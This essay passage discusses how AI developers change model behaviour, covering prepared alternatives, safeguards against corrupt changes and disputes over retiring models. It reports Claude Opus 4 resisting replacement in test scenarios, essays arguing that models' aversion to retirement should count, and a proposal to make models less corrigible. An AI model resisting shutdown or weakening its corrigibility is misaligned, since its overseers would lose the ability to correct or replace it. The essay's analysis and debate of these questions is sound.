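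Customers would dislike too much random variation in a model's behaviour. They pay for consistency, and a fault that appears in one answer out of 20 is frustrating to track down. Nobody should randomly vary whether a model refuses to tell teenagers how to make a weapon.

A separate test version would be safer. The developer could offer customers a model, for testing only, that lacks one disposition the developer might someday drop. The homework company could run its app on a version that refuses fewer requests and see whether the app had any other safeguards against giving pupils dangerous answers. The developer would have to train this version and control access to it, and testing would reveal reliance only on the dispositions that someone had thought to remove. For language models, this is still mostly an idea. The evidence that it works comes from network protocols, where engineers can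 list in advance the fields they want to vary.

### Preparing the replacement before anyone needs it

Forethought makes two proposals that start earlier, before the developer has decided to change anything.

One option is to build *transition infrastructure* for behaviour that may need to change quickly. The developer writes an alternative specification and collects comments from the legal team, the leadership and outsiders before the change is urgent. It assembles training examples, training environments and tests for the alternative, and trains an internal model, perhaps a small one, to see what goes wrong. Then it lets some of the public use the alternative, or at least tells them about it.

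The other is to watch for *wet cement* moments, when a model gains a new use or ability and nobody yet expects it to behave in any particular way. The behaviour the developer chooses then may last, and other companies may copy it. Forethought's examples include an assistant that sees the user's room through a camera and could infer much that the user never chose to share.

One reason to prepare now is that AI development could speed up sharply. Forethought imagines AI systems improving their successors so fast that a model's intelligence doubles every week for two or three months. The people in charge would be busy with urgent decisions and would probably keep the old specification, either because that felt safe or because they didn't notice they were making a choice. The AI could help rewrite it, but a better specification is harder to define than a faster algorithm, and a model with bad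 goals could use the rewrite to advance them.

How an agent treats people who are not its users is a good test of both proposals. Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that telephones plumbers to collect quotes. The developer has to decide whether the agent says at once that it is an AI, whether it may invent a cheaper quote from a rival, and what it does if a plumber threatens to post a bad review of the user. Customer demand will not produce good answers, because the plumbers didn't choose the model and can't change its settings, while the users might be happy for it to bluff. The developer should settle these questions before launch, while the agent's behaviour is still easy to change, and ideally after consulting some plumbers.

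Suppose the developer forbids the agent to invent quotes but lets it stay silent about being an AI unless someone asks. The developer isn't sure that staying silent is right, so it also prepares for the agent to announce that it is an AI at the start of each call. It agrees the wording with its lawyers, writes training calls that include the announcement, builds a test that counts how often the agent leaves it out, and tries this version in one city. If plumbers elsewhere come to feel deceived, the developer can switch to this version within weeks.

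Preparation doesn't remove the users' losses. If plumbers hang up on agents that announce themselves, users will get fewer quotes after the switch and will complain. Most of Forethought's steps reduce inertia inside the company. Only the public trial does much to reduce it among dependents, because it shows how many quotes users would lose and gives them time to get used to the idea. The developer also has to pay to prepare each alternative, though it will never use most of them. Forethought is unsure how much each step would help.

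Its leading candidate for a prepared switch is *corrigibility*, a model's readiness to accept correction and shutdown. Forethought's writer suspects that the best future may need AI systems that act more independently for the good, and wants companies to be able to turn corrigibility down quickly. The writer acknowledges that many people disagree. OpenAI seems to disagree for now, since Mowshowitz notes that a new section in the October Spec requires the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown. A tested, ready-made way of making models less corrigible would be as valuable to a developer with bad reasons for using it, or to someone who had stolen it, as to a developer with good reasons.

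### Protection from an owner or a government

Every remedy so far has the same problem, because a company that can correct its model's politics in a week can also corrupt them just as quickly.

Public expectations, the source of what Forethought calls norm-setting inertia, are one defence against harmful changes. If people are used to impartial models, a government that demands flattering coverage has to ask for a visible break with normal behaviour. If impartiality had never become normal, the same demand might look harmless or go unnoticed. The defence is stronger when people watch specifications closely, but they may then resist neutral changes too, much as sports fans check even small rule changes to see which team they favour.

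It also works only for behaviour that the public has settled views about. MacAskill and Davidson think the public could come to either criticise or tolerate companies that let customers fine-tune away a model's ethical limits. Either attitude would be equally hard to change once it became the norm.

For this reason Forethought advises companies to start with behaviour that would be good at almost any level of intelligence and in almost any economy. It lists only deep and consistent honesty, and impartiality without loyalty to a small group. Resistance to changing these defaults does little harm. For almost all other behaviour, including corrigibility, nobody knows enough to want it locked in.

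Customers' dependence protects against harmful changes to a model much less well than public opinion does. It slows changes in proportion to how much software they would break, whether or not the changes are good. It protects the flattery behind the valuations as much as the refusals behind the homework app. It also gives no protection where corruption would matter most. For example, an owner could secretly train a model to help the owner's allies in a disputed election without breaking any customer's parser.

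### Slowing bad changes without slowing good ones

Publishing each change, with a reason, probably comes closest to discouraging harmful changes without hindering useful ones. An owner can announce that the model will now answer pharmacists' questions about doses with no drawback except the effort of writing it up, but a change that makes the model favour the owner's products would lose nearly all its value to the owner if it were public. An owner with that aim won't publish the change, so outsiders also need to test successive versions for unannounced changes. They can do this for common questions about politicians or products, but they will struggle to detect behaviour that appears only in a crisis or when a prompt contains a particular name.

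A company can also make some behaviour harder to change than the rest. OpenAI's chain of command lets users and developers adjust tone but not the red lines. But it does not bind OpenAI itself, which moved a rule from one level to another in October with a changelog entry. To bind itself, a company would need something like a waiting period or outside approval for changes to its rules on honesty and impartiality. Either would also delay good corrections to those rules, which may be acceptable if such corrections are rare.

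A company could also make it easy to return to the previous version and harder to introduce a new one. OpenAI's rollback of the April 2025 update took about a day once it began. An easy rollback would let the company undo a corrupt change quickly. The company would lose little if someone undid a good change by mistake, since it could reintroduce that change later. But a rollback doesn't fix an old flaw, because the previous version has it too.

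MacAskill and Davidson suggest *compromise alignment*, which means working out in advance what a broad coalition of powerful parties can accept, getting their agreement, and letting them verify that the models comply. Governments will not accept powerful AI that might help to overthrow them, and MacAskill and Davidson argue that it would be better to reach agreement before the systems are capable of this than to wait for governments to object. Such an agreement would make a later power grab more conspicuous. It would also be very hard to amend, and the people with the least power would have had the least say in it, even though they have the most to fear from a corrupted model.

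### Objections to retiring models at all

A few people oppose retirement on the models' behalf. Starlight (2026) argues in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to being retired, so retiring them anyway is disrespectful. Starlight also believes the practice makes future models less safe. The essay is unfinished and was written for the research group Anima Labs, whose founders did not review it.

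The founders had earlier made a fuller case in *On Deprecations* (Tessera and Janus, 2025). They assume that companies keep the weights of retired models, but argue that retirement is still at least partly irreversible. A model in service becomes part of conversations, relationships and communities, which dissolve while it is away and do not simply resume if it comes back. In their view, a later Claude does not continue them because it differs too much from its predecessor. They argue that companies should wait before retiring models, because nobody knows whether models have interests that matter morally and keeping models available costs little.

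Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* lists four downsides of retiring a model: the loss to users attached to it, the loss to research, a safety risk and, most speculatively, risks to the model's welfare. The safety risk appeared in fictional test scenarios, where Claude Opus 4 used ethical means to argue against its replacement when it could, and misbehaved when it had no other option. Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, though it does not promise to act on them.

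Anthropic acted on one model's preferences. When it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users of the Claude app, and to others through the API on request. Opus 3 had said it would like to keep sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no similar commitment for other models.

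Evidence about what models want is hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement, and Opus 3 described itself as at peace with it. Tessera and Janus reply that the answers depend heavily on the interviewer's skill, and that training models against fear of retirement teaches them to hide it. Starlight reports that newer models are much less averse to retirement, and suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. They may have, but if calm is taken as a sign of deeper damage while protest still counts against retirement, it is difficult to see what answer from a model would count in favour of retiring it.

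The cost of keeping models available is also disputed. Anthropic says this cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. A commentator in *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* wonders how cost can be decisive when OpenAI offers about a hundred models through its API. Tessera and Janus add that one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still popular on OpenRouter when Anthropic retired it. They propose retiring a model only when demand falls below a sustainable level, or handing old models to a foundation to run.

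Neither proposal deals well with a model that is popular because of its flaw. A rule based on demand would have kept the GPT-4o of 2025 available for as long as enough people wanted a model that told them they were right. Tessera and Janus consider the objection that old models are dangerous, but they respond mainly about misuse, arguing that criminals have better tools and that anyone can download a model with its refusals removed. That is a fair answer about criminals, but it does not help a lonely user whose delusions the model encourages. For that user's sake, a flawed model should not stay in general use. Opus 3 is not a test of this problem, because Anthropic considered it the company's best-aligned model when it was released.

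Restricted access would address much of both concerns. Tessera and Janus themselves suggest, as a second best, that a risky old model could stay open to researchers, with monitoring and limits on use. The model would keep having conversations, the research would continue, and the developer could correct the default for everyone else, but the people who loved talking to the model would lose access to it.
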